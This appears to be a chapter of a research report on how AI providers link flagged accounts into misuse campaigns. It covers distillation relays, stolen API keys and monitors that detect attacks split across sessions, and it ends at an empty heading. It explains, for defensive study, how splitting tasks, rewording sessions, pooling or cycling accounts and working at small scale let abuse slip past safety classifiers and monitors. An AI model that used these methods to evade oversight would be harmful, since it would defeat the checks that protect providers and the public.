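Radar systems have to separate aircraft that fly close together. When a new blip could belong to either of two aircraft, a system that decides at once may follow the wrong one from then on. Multiple hypothesis tracking keeps several explanations of the blips, gives each a probability, and drops the unlikely ones as more blips arrive.

Schwoegler, Holsopple and colleagues (2011) took up the idea in *On the application of multiple hypothesis tracking to the cyber domain* because analysts were still sorting data into individual attacks largely by hand. *Multiple Hypothesis Tracking* (Schwoegler, Blackman and colleagues, 2012), a patent application from the defence company Raytheon, defines a track as a set of observations and describes a system that calculates the probability that they all belong to one target or one linked set of events.

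Suppose an AI provider already knows of a phishing ring and a malware seller, and a newly flagged account resembles both. The investigator gives the ring a probability of 50%, the seller 40% and somebody new 10%. A method that has to choose immediately puts the account with the ring. The next day, the account sends code that contains the address of the seller's private server. Say this had a 50% chance of happening if the account was the seller's and a 1% chance otherwise. The probability for the seller is now

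(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.97

An investigator who had kept all three explanations can switch to the right one without having to undo a merger.

The drawback is the number of possible explanations, which grows quickly with the number of flags. Three flags can be grouped in 5 ways, ten in 115,975 ways and twenty in about 52 trillion. *Multi-Stage Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking* describes managing this number as a challenge even for ordinary surveillance, and proposes splitting the work into stages when targets are dense. A radar system can discard most explanations immediately because an aircraft can't jump 100 kilometres between two blips. But an operator can open a new account that has nothing visible in common with the last one, so far more explanations remain.

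### How false links chain

Simpler methods avoid the problem by following chains of links. If flag A links to B, and B links to C, all three go into one group. This works well in small tests but can fail suddenly on large datasets.

Even a low error rate per pair can produce many false links. A set of 10,000 flags forms about 50 million pairs, so if a method wrongly links 1 in every 5,000 unrelated pairs, it makes about 10,000 false links. Each link joins two flags, so each flag has two false links on average.

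Random-graph theory, the mathematics of networks with links placed by chance, predicts what happens next. Let S be the share of flags in the largest group. A flag stays outside that group only if none of its links leads into it. With an average of two links, each of which has a chance S of leading there, the probability of staying outside is e^(−2S). This gives

S = 1 − e^(−2S)

and the solution is S ≈ 0.80. About 8,000 of the 10,000 flags end up in one group, even if no two of them have the same operator.

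The outcome depends on the average number of false links per flag. Below one, the groups stay small. Above one, a giant group forms and grows quickly. At a fixed error rate, the average rises with the number of flags:

| Flags | False links per flag | Share of flags in the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.5 | About 1% |
| 7,500 | 1.5 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 80% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 98% |

A provider could therefore test a method on 2,500 flags and find few problems, then get a useless result on 20,000 flags even though the method's accuracy per pair is the same.

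Correct links increase the damage from false ones. Suppose the 10,000 flags come from 500 campaigns of 20 flags each, and the method has correctly linked all the flags within each campaign. A single false link between flags from two campaigns then merges both campaigns entirely. Each of a campaign's 20 flags can form a false link with any of the 9,980 flags from other campaigns, so if the method links 1 in 5,000 unrelated pairs, each campaign has about 40 false links and practically all the campaigns merge. To get below one false link per campaign, the method would have to link fewer than about 1 in 200,000 unrelated pairs.

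The calculation assumes that false links fall at random, but in practice they concentrate around shared traits such as a popular VPN. Many of them therefore connect flags that are already in the same group, so the largest group may be smaller than the formula predicts. But a single common trait can also put a thousand flags into one group without any chaining.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to require a higher similarity score before linking two flags, but current scores leave little room to raise the threshold. If the combined score for tools and wording from Park and colleagues' test again follows bell curves, a threshold that links 1 in 5,000 unrelated pairs would link only about 1% of related pairs. A campaign of 20 flags has 190 pairs, so about two pairs would link and the remaining flags would stay ungrouped. A threshold that links 1 in 200,000 unrelated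 pairs would link fewer than 1 in 1,000 related pairs.

An investigator can also keep the threshold and change the rule for joining a group. Under the chaining rule, a flag joins if it links to any one member. With 10,000 flags and false links in 1 of every 5,000 pairs, a group of ten would gain about 20 unrelated flags directly, not counting any that then join through those 20. If a flag has to link to two members, the expected number of unrelated flags that join directly falls to about 0.02, provided that the false links are independent.

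The stricter two-link rule breaks up campaigns that change over time. Suppose an operator's first two accounts share a payment card, the second and third share a server, and the third and fourth share a script. Chaining groups all four accounts. The two-link rule stops after the first pair, because the third account links only to the second. Operators who replace one thing at a time leave this kind of trail, and so do intruders who move from machine to machine.

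Requiring two independent kinds of evidence has a much larger effect on false links. If cards and prompt wording each wrongly link 1 in 5,000 pairs, both wrongly link only 1 in 25 million, which leaves about two false links among all 10,000 flags. The requirement also misses more true links. If each kind of evidence connects 60% of related pairs, only 36% have both. Two kinds of evidence can also easily fail to be independent, as with the seller whose accounts all share a proxy, an email service and a bank.

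Another remedy, used in FireEye's model, is to give less weight to traits that many flags share. Linking every pair of flags that share a trait creates 499,500 links if 1,000 flags have the trait, but only one if two do.

Giving less weight to common traits can hide the largest campaigns. A trait that 3,000 accounts share may be common only because one operator runs them all. To tell a popular service from a big campaign, the provider has to check how often the trait occurs among customers with no flags. That check fails if the operator uses a service that many ordinary customers also use.

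All these remedies put each flag or account into exactly one group, whereas overlapping membership allows it to belong to several. Suppose account R carries 60 requests for one operator, 30 for a second and 10 for a third, and each operator also uses accounts of its own. A method that allows one group per account must either assign all of R to the first operator, which misplaces 40 requests, or merge the three operators' groups through R. With overlapping membership, R appears in three groups with shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the groups stay separate because the method does not link other accounts to each other through R.

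Allowing multiple memberships makes the results harder to trust. A method that can add memberships without limit can explain any coincidence by adding another, so it needs a penalty for each addition, and someone has to choose how large that penalty is. The groups also become harder to count or act on. A provider considering a ban has to decide about the whole account, even when only 10% of the account's requests belong to the campaign.

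### Accounts with many operators

Shared accounts have become common enough that attackers can download tools for running them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes two practices with opposite effects on grouping. One is account cycling, in which a program opens accounts, uses them briefly and replaces them. UNC6201, Google's name for a group linked to China, tried to use a public script that registers premium AI accounts, gets past the CAPTCHA and text-message check, and then cancels the accounts. Cycling spreads one operator's activity over many accounts, which leads to split errors.

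The other practice is pooling accounts. UNC5673, another group linked to China, used a tool called Claude-Relay-Service to combine accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models and share their cost. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that such tools can hide individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring. Pooling leads to merge errors because it puts several users behind one account. It can also split one user's activity among three companies, each of which has only part of the record.

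Many of the best-documented cases of pooling concern distillation. The largest that Anthropic has measured was Alibaba's, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At its peak, it sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second. Some of the accounts had also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, since the same proxy services work for many organisations. An investigator who linked accounts by proxy service would therefore merge the campaigns of three competitors. Treating each account as one operator would also merge campaigns, but only those that shared the account.

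Anthropic found that Moonshot had gone further by silently forwarding requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude, showing them Claude's answers, and saving some of the exchanges to train its own models. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or about 56 per account. That is fewer than six a day, which would not look unusual for an ordinary user. Zhipu, another Chinese company, put at least 770,000 exchanges through 273 accounts in a similar period, or about 2,800 per account. A monitor that looks for unusually busy accounts would have had a much better chance of catching Zhipu than Moonshot.

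The relayed users included a person probably affiliated with the Chinese military and an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, who both thought they were using Kimi. The first uploaded data from surveillance cameras and asked whether a particular individual was behaving abnormally. The engineer's requests contained working passwords.

Such a request is hard to attribute to a single operator. The user directed the surveillance, Moonshot directed the collection of Claude's answers, and the proxy service ran the fraudulent accounts. Each pursued a different objective, so one request can belong to several campaigns. If a provider grouped all 5,380 accounts and labelled the group "surveillance" because of the camera footage, the label would be wrong for nearly every request. DeepSeek also relayed its customers' requests, including some from a person working with data from an agency of Russia's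 defence ministry.

Anthropic points out that when an API key is stolen, its legitimate owner appears responsible for whatever the thief does. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on other people's keys. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity platform and continued an attack on a nonprofit organisation. The criminal who moved from hotel booking platforms to AI companies switched automatically to a victim's keys after stealing them. If the provider linked accounts used in the same attack, it would group the owners of the stolen keys with the attacker.

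In these cases, several operators share an account, and each operator uses many accounts. No threshold for linking accounts can both separate the operators who share an account and group the accounts that each operator uses, so the provider has to start from a unit smaller than an account.

### Sessions and requests as the unit

A session is a series of exchanges with a shared history, such as one conversation or one run of an AI agent. It usually has only one user, even on a shared account. In 2026 Anthropic investigated an account used to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them produced the application in about an hour. That hour of activity could be a sensible unit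 for grouping flags, unlike the account as a whole.

A provider can sometimes follow a session from one account to another, because programs that call a model through an API usually resend the conversation with each request. If requests from two accounts begin with the same twenty pages of private conversation, they almost certainly belong to the same session. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from altering the messages that precede Claude's reasoning in a longer conversation. This change was meant to prevent distillation, but it should also make it harder for an operator to disguise a session by editing its history.

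Many requests have no history to match. A distillation campaign may use a fresh session for each question, so each session contains only one request. Smaller units also bring back the chaining problem. At a false-link rate of 1 in 5,000, Moonshot's 5,380 accounts would have about one false link each, roughly the point at which a giant group starts to form, while its 300,000 requests would have about 60 each. The error rate for requests would probably be higher than 1 in 5,000, because a single request contains less evidence than an account with a payment history. Grouping sessions is a compromise, since there are fewer sessions than requests and a session is less likely than an account to mix campaigns.

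Even a single session may contain traces of more than one party. In a relayed request, the subject, the target and most of the wording come from the customer, while the account, payment card, network address and any added text come from the relay. Anthropic found that Alibaba's system inserted a fixed prompt into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A provider could use such a prompt to trace the distillation campaign through accounts that also served other customers, whatever the rest of the request was about.

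The two sets of traits should produce two groupings, one of the people who wrote the requests and one of those who passed them on. Confusing the two can implicate the wrong people. Xiaomi sent more than 400,000 requests to Claude through over 1,500 accounts. Many of the requests replayed conversations that its customers had held with its MiMo models. An investigator who grouped these by subject and wording would find clusters of software developers who never sent them to Claude, while grouping them by inserted prompts and accounts would lead to Xiaomi.

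When a key is stolen, the thief's sessions are easier to separate from the owner's if the owner's traffic is uniform. For example, if the key belongs to a shop whose customer-service bot begins every session with the same instructions, the provider can pick out a session that instead begins with orders to scan a political party's website. If the owner is a security firm or a platform with thousands of users, the thief's sessions may look like the rest of the traffic.

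Anthropic uses the traits of the relay to try to attribute a proxy service's accounts to an organisation, so that it can act against them together instead of banning them one by one. Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly advises providers to analyse network data about services that combine many accounts. This can identify whoever runs the accounts, but their customers may remain out of reach. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where the company offers no service. The operator returned within days. The researchers continued to reach Claude through partner services with zero data retention, which means the content of requests is not stored, so investigators had no past sessions to compare.

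## Misuse spread over sessions that look harmless

All the methods so far start from flags, and under Premise 4 the misuse that matters will produce some. But an operator can divide a harmful task into requests that are each acceptable, send each one in a new session where the model has no memory of the others, and combine the answers elsewhere. If none of the sessions is flagged, these methods can't link them.

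*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a published case in which people applying for remote jobs under false identities asked a model for cover letters and for answers to interview questions. Honest applicants ask for the same things, so a monitor that reads one request at a time has no good reason to flag these requests.

### How much of the signal survives

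Brown and colleagues measured how well splitting a task into smaller questions hides it. They took questions that leading models refuse and similar questions that the models answer, and had another model split both kinds into smaller ones. They tested whether Llama Guard, a safety classifier, could tell the two sets of smaller questions apart. Its AUC was 0.60, not far above chance, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks of the same questions. Training the classifier on examples of each attack raised its AUC to 0.76 on the split questions and 0.89 on the jailbreaks. Splitting a task therefore weakens the signal in a single request but doesn't always remove it.

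Weak signals can still reveal misuse when combined. The researchers built a stateful monitor, which remembers earlier requests. It picks up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from each user's history of 10 to 400 and shows them together to a language model. This raised the trained classifier's AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised the AUC of Llama-3-70B, a larger model, from 0.71 to 0.86. Both did worse when users mixed in many harmless requests, and the monitor works only if each user keeps to one account.

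CSTM-Bench, a benchmark from *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026), gives an idea of how often dividing an attack across sessions can remove every flag. It contains 26 attacks, each spread over about two dozen mostly harmless sessions. A language model judged each session separately and at first flagged at least one in every attack. A second model then reworded the flagged sessions, up to six times each, to get them past the judge while keeping details such as file paths and web addresses. After the rewording, the judge flagged nothing in 12 of the 26 attacks. Premise 4 fails for those 12, because a provider that correlated only flags would have had none to correlate.

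Azarafrooz also gave the same model more to read. One version read the full log of all sessions, and another read up to 50 messages that a separate program had picked as the most unusual. The test included 14 sets of ordinary traffic and 14 sets of harmless traffic that resembled an attack, such as a long run of routine approvals with one more request at the end.

| What the model read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary traffic | False alarms, attack-shaped traffic |
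|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 selected messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

With the full log, the model caught 5 of the 12 attacks that had raised no flag. But it missed six others that a single session, read alone, was enough to reveal. It had not run out of room, since the logs filled at most 15% of its context window. The harmless sessions seem to have made the suspicious ones harder to notice. Azarafrooz warns that with so few scenarios the differences indicate a direction at most, and all the models came from the Claude family.

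A provider can therefore detect some attacks split across sessions even when no session is flagged, if it records weaker evidence from ordinary sessions, though which evidence to record is a separate problem.

### Magnet: counting capabilities

The monitors above keep track of suspicious messages. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, argue for keeping track of what the model has produced, because a user can easily lie about the reason for a request, but a working fake login page is the same whatever reason the user gave. They first tested whether splitting up a harmful task makes it more likely to succeed, using nine models and two tasks, a phishing kit and a petrol bomb. An attempt counted as successful if it obtained at least half of the required parts. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4%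 when it was spread over separate sessions. Splitting the task made little difference for two of the nine models.

Their detector, Magnet, has four steps:

1. Experts list the attacks they are worried about and the capabilities that each attack requires. A capability is something the model has produced, such as a form that captures passwords.
2. A language model reads the answers from each session, without the user's requests, and marks every capability on the list as present (1) or absent (0).
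3. Magnet combines all sessions under one user ID. A capability counts as present if any session produced it.
4. Magnet flags the user once the combined record contains a chosen share of the capabilities for any one attack.

If vⱼ is the row of ones and zeros for session j, the combined record is

V = v₁ ∨ v₂ ∨ … ∨ vₙ

where ∨ means "or". Take an invented attack that requires five capabilities, A to E, and a user with four sessions in a week.

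| Session | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Friday | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Combined | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a threshold of 80%, Magnet flags the user on Friday, when the record reaches four of five. Wednesday's session adds nothing because it repeats Monday's. A thousand harmless sessions would add nothing either, so the user can't dilute the record with them.

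Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged single sessions, and the other used a compressed history modelled on Azarafrooz's selection, which kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks. Precision is the share of a detector's flags that were right, recall is the share of attacks it caught, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

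| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sessions | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | About 95% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 168 attacks and 168 harmless scenarios. In that case, Magnet would have caught 126 attacks, the compressed history 121 and the single-session detector 75. Most of the improvement over the single-session detector comes from looking across sessions, since Magnet would have caught five more attacks than the compressed history.

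A second test gives a somewhat better reason to prefer Magnet. The researchers copied one session of an attack many times to try to push other evidence out of the compressed history's 20 places. At 25 copies, recall had fallen from 59% to 43% for the compressed history and from 73% to 66% for Magnet. But the results were uneven, and at 15 copies the compressed history had higher recall, at 71% compared with Magnet's 62%.

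Precision would be much lower on a real service, where attackers are a far smaller share of accounts. The counts above imply six false flags among 168 harmless scenarios. If 1 account in 10,000 were assembling an attack, the same error rates would produce about 480 false flags for each correct one. The true ratio may be better, because some of the harmless scenarios were failed attacks, which are probably harder to recognize as harmless than ordinary conversations.

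Magnet can recognise only attacks that experts have already broken down into capabilities, and the study covered only two kinds of harm. The study also assumed that an attacker stays on one account. Isak and Dressman suggest adding up capabilities by payment card, device or network address instead, though operators can change these too. Magnet also has to read the answers from every session, flagged or not. A provider could keep the rows of ones and zeros after deleting the conversations, but investigators could not then check whether a mark was correct.

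### Risk scores in security operations

Network defenders have been adding up weak evidence in a similar way since about 2018. In risk-based alerting, each alert adds to a risk score for the user or machine it concerns, and an analyst investigates only when the total passes a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each be too trivial to review, but if all three occur on one machine within a day, malware may be stealing data.

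Companies had reported good results from risk-based alerting, but nobody had evaluated it systematically before Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*. They scored every alert so that analysts could start with the highest scores and stop when they ran out of time. They tested, on eight sets of alerts, five reasons for giving an alert a high score, looking at other alerts within a minute, an hour or a day. These are the average results for each reason with its best time window.

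| What raises an alert's score | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Many different types of alert on the same machine | 0.87 |
| Many alerts on the same machine | 0.81 |
| High severity, as set by the rule's author | 0.72 |
| Irregular timing | 0.57 |
| A rare type of alert | 0.48 |
| Weighted combination of all five | 0.92 |

The weights for each data set came from the other seven, so they did not depend on that set's own labels. In one set, 51 of 1,819 alerts came from an attack. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 50 of them, while sorting by severity would have put about eight there.

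Counting distinct rules triggered worked better than counting total triggers, which supports ignoring repeats, as Magnet does. A faulty program may trigger one rule a thousand times, but an attack with several steps tends to trigger several rules.

Variety worked best with a one-hour window, and Uetz and colleagues point out that attackers could leave longer gaps between steps. Magnet has no time limit, so waiting does not help an attacker, but ordinary users' records can only grow.

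The evidence for risk-based alerting also has limits. Seven of the eight data sets came from test networks with simulated users. The eighth came from a real company, but the researchers staged the attack. The best scores depend on alerts that arrive after the one in question. With only earlier alerts, the mean AUC of the combination fell from 0.92 to 0.75.

An AI provider could imitate risk-based alerting by storing suspicion scores too low to trigger a flag, but it would have to add them up by account, which is a less reliable unit than a machine.

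### Merged and split accounts

The identifier under which a monitor adds up activity is its grouping key. A wrong key can make harmless activity look like an attack. Suppose again that an attack requires five capabilities, and that each appears in 5% of ordinary accounts, independently of the others. The chance that one ordinary account has all five is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose that a provider merges n unrelated accounts by mistake. The group lacks a given capability only if every account lacks it, so the chance that the group has all five is

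(1 − 0.95ⁿ)⁵

| Accounts merged | Chance of all five capabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 10 million |
| 10 | 1% |
| 20 | 11% |
| 50 | 67% |

If a provider grouped fifty innocent people together, they would look like one attacker two times out of three. An account that a proxy service shares among fifty customers has the same problem even before the provider groups anything.

Long use of an account can have the same effect as a merger. If the 5% refers to one month of use and the months are independent, a single account has a 67% chance of showing all five capabilities after fifty months. Real users repeat themselves, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a provider that used Magnet for years would probably need to let old marks expire.

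The figure for a single account is also too low if capabilities tend to occur together. Say 1% of accounts belong to security testers, each with a 50% chance of having any given capability. Then about 3 accounts in 10,000 will have all five, even if no other accounts do, which is a thousand times as many as if capabilities occurred independently.

Splitting a real campaign hides the attack. If an operator obtains each of the five capabilities on a different account, Magnet flags none of the accounts. If the provider starts from one of these accounts and has a 60% chance of linking each of the other four to it, it has only a 13% chance (0.6⁴) of assembling all five capabilities.

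Lowering the threshold to four capabilities would raise that to 48%. But a group of fifty unrelated accounts would then pass the threshold 95% of the time. A lower threshold therefore makes up for split errors only if merge errors are rare.

### Adding up evidence across accounts

A provider can group sessions by their content instead of relying on user IDs. Investigators have done this by hand. The espionage group GTG-1002 gave its AI agents small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic uncovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues automated a similar process in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026).

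The monitor gives each request a suspicion score and an embedding, then assigns it to the cluster with the most similar content, whichever account it came from. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious examples. When enough of these examples have moderately high scores, a language model reads them together and decides whether they are parts of one attack. The language model is used so rarely that about 99% of requests have almost no extra delay.

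The researchers hid divided attacks among harmless conversations. At a ratio of 100 harmless conversations to each harmful one, the monitor stopped at least one request in 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught at most 55% of attacks at the same rate of wrong refusals. The hypothetical provider with 10 million conversations a day would wrongly refuse something in about 147,000 of them. The first monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and a real provider may have a ratio far higher than 100 to one.

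Six people spent two months trying to defeat the monitor and exposed both kinds of grouping error. Changes in vocabulary could split an attack between neighbouring clusters, so no cluster had enough evidence. Ambiguous examples could also stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms about other users. In response, Brown and colleagues compared each request with several related clusters and removed duplicates. They also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people reuse variants of a prompt across accounts.

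*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a provider has no usable account data. It trains a model to give similar embeddings to pieces of the same harmful task, even when the pieces concern different subjects. This could make unrelated people interested in related topics look like one attacker, so a second, unmodified model acts as a check. The system recognised more than 76% of harmful tasks that were new to it, with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

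Two of the same researchers later examined how well such a monitor can work without knowing who will combine the answers. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a monitor exact information about which part of a harmful task each request would supply. When the monitor kept one record for all users, it stopped every attack but also blocked about 22% of the ordinary requests for the same parts. When it kept a separate record for each identifiable user, it blocked no ordinary requests but stopped none of the attacks in which every request came from a new identity that the provider could not link to the others.

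The tasks were artificial programming problems, and the 22% applies only to requests that overlap with an attack. But the monitor already had perfect information about content, so better classifiers would not have closed the gap. A monitor that also had data on which requests shared a recipient stopped every attack without blocking any ordinary requests. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs evidence from outside the conversations, such as payment records or reliable identity checks, or a way to make new identities expensive.

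## Campaigns among ordinary users who behave alike

An operator who gives every account its own payment card, address and device removes most of the evidence, other than the requests themselves, that could link the accounts. The provider can still compare the requests. Similar requests from two accounts are weak evidence of a link, but fifty accounts used to ask about the same unusual subject in one week might stand out as a group. Premise 2 holds for groups only if the accounts in a campaign resemble one another more than ordinary users' accounts do.

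Benign coordination is similar behaviour by unrelated or legitimate users, such as hundreds of students asking about the same problems before a deadline, or a company's scripts sending one template from several accounts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports high rates of repeated and near-identical prompts, both within a month and across months, on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) identifies prompt templates that many users apparently shared in WildChat, a public log of conversations with OpenAI's models.

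### A monitor for groups of accounts

Khilar used WildChat to study how well a provider can detect a distillation campaign from the content of requests alone. The campaign spreads its requests over many accounts, each about as active as a typical user. Once a week, a monitor looks for a group of accounts whose requests, taken together, are unusual compared with those of groups in past weeks.

The monitor first turns each request into an embedding and combines an account's embeddings into a topic fingerprint. An account that keeps returning to one subject gets a strong fingerprint, because embeddings of widely varied subjects largely cancel out. The monitor then compares the fingerprint with the one expected for an account of that size, based on the previous four weeks of traffic. The difference shows how far the account deviates from normal, so a subject that is always popular doesn't count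 as unusual.

The next step is to find accounts that deviate together. Suppose three accounts have these deviations, in invented units:

| Account | Maths | Cooking | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 9 |

P and Q belong to a campaign, and R is a student with a chemistry exam. Khilar's original version multiplies the deviations of every pair of accounts, and also each account's deviations by themselves. P and Q together give 2 × 3 = 6, but R with itself gives 81, so the student dominates the result while acting alone. An improved version, called hollowed selection, ignores each account's match with itself and compares only the directions of the deviations:

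similarity of a and b = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

For P and Q this is 6 / (2 × √10) ≈ 0.95, and for either of them paired with R it is 0. The monitor now picks out P and Q. With hundreds of accounts, it finds the strongest common direction and picks out the fewest accounts that make up half of it.

The monitor then scores the chosen group using two measures: how concentrated the group's requests are on a broad subject, relative to independent requests, and how concentrated they are at the level of near-copies. The score is the logarithm of the first number minus the logarithm of the second. A group with values of 40 and 2 scores ln 40 − ln 2 ≈ 3.0, while users who paste one template might have values of 40 and 30 and score only 0.3. Khilar designed the score this way because of a belief that distillers avoid near-copies and ordinary groups don't. Later tests contradicted this explanation, because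 exact repeats in a campaign lowered the detection rate only from 79% to 73%. The score's practical advantage was that its threshold stayed valid from week to week.

The threshold is based on the scores of whole past weeks and is chosen to give a false alarm in 1% of weeks without a campaign. Shuffling accounts or requests to create artificial "normal" weeks is unsuitable because it destroys the benign coordination that the monitor must not flag. Thresholds that were set once and never updated caused false alarms in 12% of later weeks without a campaign.

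### The most distinctive ordinary group

A monitor of this kind will find some group every week. It can detect a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users. Khilar calls this threshold the benign-coordination barrier. If the top harmless group scores below 3 in 99% of weeks, the barrier is 3, and a campaign that scores 2.5 will go unnoticed however many accounts it has. The barrier depends on a provider's ordinary customers, so one provider may easily detect a campaign that another can't.

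Khilar's first proposition limits the chance of detecting a campaign when a harmless group behaves exactly as the campaign would. If such a group appears in a share π of weeks and the test's false-alarm rate is α, that chance is at most α / π.

Take 1,000 weeks without a campaign, and suppose that a harmless group of this kind appears in 50 of them, or 5%. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate can raise an alarm in at most 10 of the 1,000. Even if all ten alarms fall in the 50 weeks with the harmless group, the test responds to that group only 10 times out of 50. A week with the campaign looks the same as one of those 50, so the test detects the campaign at most 20% of the time:

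0.01 / 0.05 = 0.20

If the harmless group appeared every other week, the limit would be 2%. If it appeared in 1% of weeks or fewer, the proposition would set no limit. A better model of what people ask would not raise the limit, because the requests do not differ. The provider could raise it by tolerating more false alarms, but the extra alarms would include the harmless groups.

Few harmless groups will match a campaign exactly. The assumption that they do is most plausible for a relay such as Moonshot's, because its requests come from real users. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and mixing many customers' requests in one account might still create a detectable pattern.

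When a campaign differs only slightly from harmless groups, the provider can add up evidence over time. The expected wait is about ln(1/α) / D weeks, where D is the average log-likelihood ratio from one week's evidence. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, the wait is 4.6 / 0.5, or about nine weeks. The formula assumes that the campaign's behavior stays the same and that each week's evidence is independent.

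### What the monitor caught

Khilar developed the monitor on about a million messages from 56 weeks of WildChat and tested it on the last 24 of those weeks. The log has no account names, so each scrambled network address stood in for an account. In each test, 50 of the accounts became colluders, meaning members of the campaign, and together sent about 1,640 requests a week, or 33 each. This is how often the original version of the monitor detected different kinds of groups:

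| What the group sent | Share of weeks detected |
|---|---|
| Maths problems written by people | 94% |
| Generated maths problems | 79% to 93% |
| Generated programming tasks | 62% |
| Real users' requests on one narrow subject | 12% |
| Generated tasks on many subjects | 1% |
| Random requests from real users | 1% |

Monitors that looked at one account at a time caught the maths and programming campaigns in at most 1% of weeks, because each colluder looked ordinary alone. A monitor that compared whole groups of accounts did better, but only on focused campaigns. It did no worse on problems written by people than on generated ones. It detects groups of accounts that share an unusual subject, whatever their reason for sharing it.

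A legitimate customer choosing between AI models may benchmark them by running a standard set of test questions, sometimes all on one subject, from several accounts. When harmless groups of three or ten accounts ran a set of school maths problems, they triggered the monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as distillation did. An exam covering many subjects triggered it in only 2% to 7%. For maths, the likelihood ratio between distillation and benchmarking is close to 1, so the alarm gives an investigator almost no help in telling them apart.

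Khilar had made many design choices after seeing results on the 24 test weeks, so those results could overstate the monitor's performance. The final test therefore used a frozen version of the monitor on 17 later weeks, from May to September 2024, that had not influenced any design choice. The original version detected the generated maths campaign in 86% of these weeks. A second version, hollowed selection, detected it in 100%, and a third, which scores several candidate groups each week, detected it in 97%. The false alarm rate was 1.8% to 1.9%, nearly twice the intended 1%. Hollowed selection also flagged every benchmarking run from ten accounts, but only 34% of those from three. An operator who knows about the monitor can make a campaign harder to detect, though this usually hinders the campaign somewhat.

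Ordinary users behaved more alike in the later weeks than in the development weeks. Khilar measured this by dividing the strength of the strongest common direction in a real week by that of the strongest one after shuffling requests between accounts. A ratio of 1 would mean accounts were no more coordinated than expected by chance. The ratio was 1.14 in the development weeks and 2.22 in the later ones. A provider can compute the same ratio from its own logs, and would have to keep doing so, because campaigns that a monitor detects well one year may be much harder to detect the next.

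Some of this apparent coordination may be an artifact of the data. Khilar notes that a shared network address merges several people into one "account", while a VPN can split one person into several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), another study of WildChat, discarded addresses that appeared with more than three countries, states or languages, and still advises caution about results for individual users. It also found that some of the most regular users sent many prompts from identical templates, for tasks such as translation. WildChat's users got free access to the models in exchange for sharing their conversations, so a paid service for businesses could have far more scripts and templates, or different ones.

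### Fifty accounts among many thousands

The colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 colluders would be 0.05%. Khilar tried larger populations and found that when colluders were 2.5% of accounts or fewer, every method either missed the campaign or raised too many false alarms to be usable.

In an experiment that helps explain the failure, Khilar kept the campaign the same while adding ordinary accounts, and used the correct answers to set a threshold with 1% false alarms. The original version of the monitor detected the campaign every time when the 50 colluders were among 250 accounts (20%), 42% of the time among 2,500 (2%), and never among 10,000 (0.5%). But when Khilar gave the monitor the correct 50 accounts, their score passed the threshold at every population size, so the campaign was still distinctive enough to detect.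 The monitor missed it because it selected other groups to score, as a larger population contains more ordinary users with strong shared interests.

Scoring several groups each week largely solved this problem when thresholds were set from the correct answers, finding 93% to 100% of campaigns in populations of up to 10,000. With thresholds that a provider could actually set, the false alarm rate was at best 5%, five times the target. Real populations of that size are probably harder, because the test populations combined accounts from different weeks of the year, which removes most of the coordination among people reacting to the same event or deadline.

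### Starting from accounts already known

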